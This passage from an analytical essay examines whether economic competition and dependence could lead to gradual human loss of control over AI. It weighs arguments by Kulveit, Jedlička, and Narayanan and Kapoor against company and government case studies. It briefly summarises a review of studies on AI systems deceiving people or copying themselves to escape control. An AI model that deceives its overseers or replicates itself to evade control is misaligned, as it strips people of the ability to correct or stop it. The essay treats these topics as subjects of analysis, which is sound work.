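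Competition drives the process. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose ground to those that don't. Reviewing half of its agents' decisions would cost Larkfield an extra £657,000 a year, and customers comparing kettle prices would not see the extra review. AI labour can also be copied much faster than a person can be trained, and employing people brings taxes and legal duties that do not apply to software.

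Expectations can speed this up. A student who thinks that AI will soon do bookkeeping has less reason to study it, and a company that thinks so has less reason to train her. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. It can cause a shortage of bookkeepers before AI is good enough to replace them, which gives companies another reason to use AI.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat erosion of control as a danger separate from AI agents that escape human control. They worry that dependence reinforces itself, because every task that moves to AI makes it harder to manage without AI and easier to delegate the next task. They also describe how countries with more AI chips could outcompete the rest. A government that made its companies keep people in charge might therefore worry about falling behind countries that did not.

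For the same reason, reversal is harder for a whole industry than for one firm. Larkfield can probably find three experienced clerks. But if a thousand retailers each want three in the same month, after years in which none of them trained any, there may not be enough to hire.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that public objections might not reverse this shift, because companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which lets them profit more. They describe a milder outcome, in which people stay prosperous but have little say over where the economy goes, and a worse one, in which people struggle to afford land, energy and food. Each step in the argument is plausible, and some of the early ones, such as reduced hiring, are already happening at companies. The later steps depend on AI that can replace people at nearly all mental work, and on governments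 failing to redistribute income or restore human control in time.

### Why it might not happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, they describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although technology has always provoked responses that slowed or redirected it. People organise, governments intervene, and countries adopt the same technology at different speeds. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

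Jedlička emphasizes how people interpret what is happening. A bank can fail because its customers believe that it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to take people's livelihoods could cause strikes, bans or political upheaval well before AI is able to do so. He calls a break of this kind a social singularity. If he is right, a smooth slide is less likely but serious conflict is more likely, so his argument is a poor reason for complacency.

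The criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance and explain why they expect it to fail. Jedlička's historical examples show that societies can redirect technology, but he presents them as illustrations and does not claim that AI will follow the same course. His list of mechanisms includes lock-in, where early choices become hard to undo, which supports Kulveit and colleagues' view. His better argument is that forecasters should estimate how strong the opposition would be instead of assuming the trend will continue.

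Companies might keep AI under control even without a public backlash. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread slowly and that companies have their own reasons to control it. Much of the evidence on adoption fits this argument. Only about a quarter of US businesses reported using AI in autumn 2026, and far fewer had delegated core work to it. Slow adoption gives companies time to learn from each other's failures, as the banks did from the attack on Hugging Face.

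The banks' treatment of their customers' AI agents shows that a company can have strong and selfish reasons to keep control. In October 2026, Charles Schwab and Citigroup joined JPMorgan Chase in saying that they did not let outside AI agents act in customers' accounts, according to Hunton's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). Wells Fargo still allows them but has rewritten its terms to put the risk on the customer. Besides creating a security risk, agents could lose the banks money, by one estimate $47 billion a year, if they move savings to accounts that pay more interest. A company has weaker reasons to keep control when someone else bears the loss, as with the 970 job applicants whose applications Larkfield's recruiter never read.

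The October 2026 review by Uuk and colleagues leaves the dispute unresolved. They examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control, such as deceiving people or copying itself. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which describes the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of the event. Most of the studies used artificial settings, and none gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. The systems studied dated from mid-2025 or earlier.

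The review covers only AI systems that actively resist people and excludes passive loss of control, so its verdict is not evidence for or against Kulveit and colleagues' argument. A refund agent that never deceived anyone would score well on all eight properties, but Larkfield could still be unable to manage without it.

### What the reversals show

The two sides disagree first about whether a company that brings people back will lose ground to competitors. Klarna kept growing after it started hiring people for customer service again, but it also kept its AI assistant. Its example shows that a company can add people and stay competitive, but doesn't show whether it could do so without the assistant.

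They also disagree about whether anyone will notice in time. Commonwealth Bank reversed its job cuts within weeks because the affected staff were still at the company, could see from the incoming calls what was wrong, and had a union to report it. This is an example of the negative feedback Jedlička describes. Job applicants who never learn that software ranked them low can't report the problem in the same way, and Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday is well into its fourth year.

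Governments can still intervene. A single US government order cut off access to Fable 5 worldwide within hours, and California has limited the use of software to dismiss workers. These cases count against the idea that states already depend too much on AI companies to act. However, the order concerned national security, not jobs or oversight, and hardly anyone relied on the model yet. Shutting down a system that processes most of a country's loans would be a much harder decision.

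Whether people keep the ability to do the work matters most for passive loss of control, but the evidence on it is thinnest. Commonwealth Bank still had its 45 workers, and Klarna's suppliers still employed a few thousand people who did the same job. When Fable 5 disappeared, Anthropic's customers moved to another AI model rather than to human staff. None of these companies had to recover a task years after the last people who knew how to do it had left.
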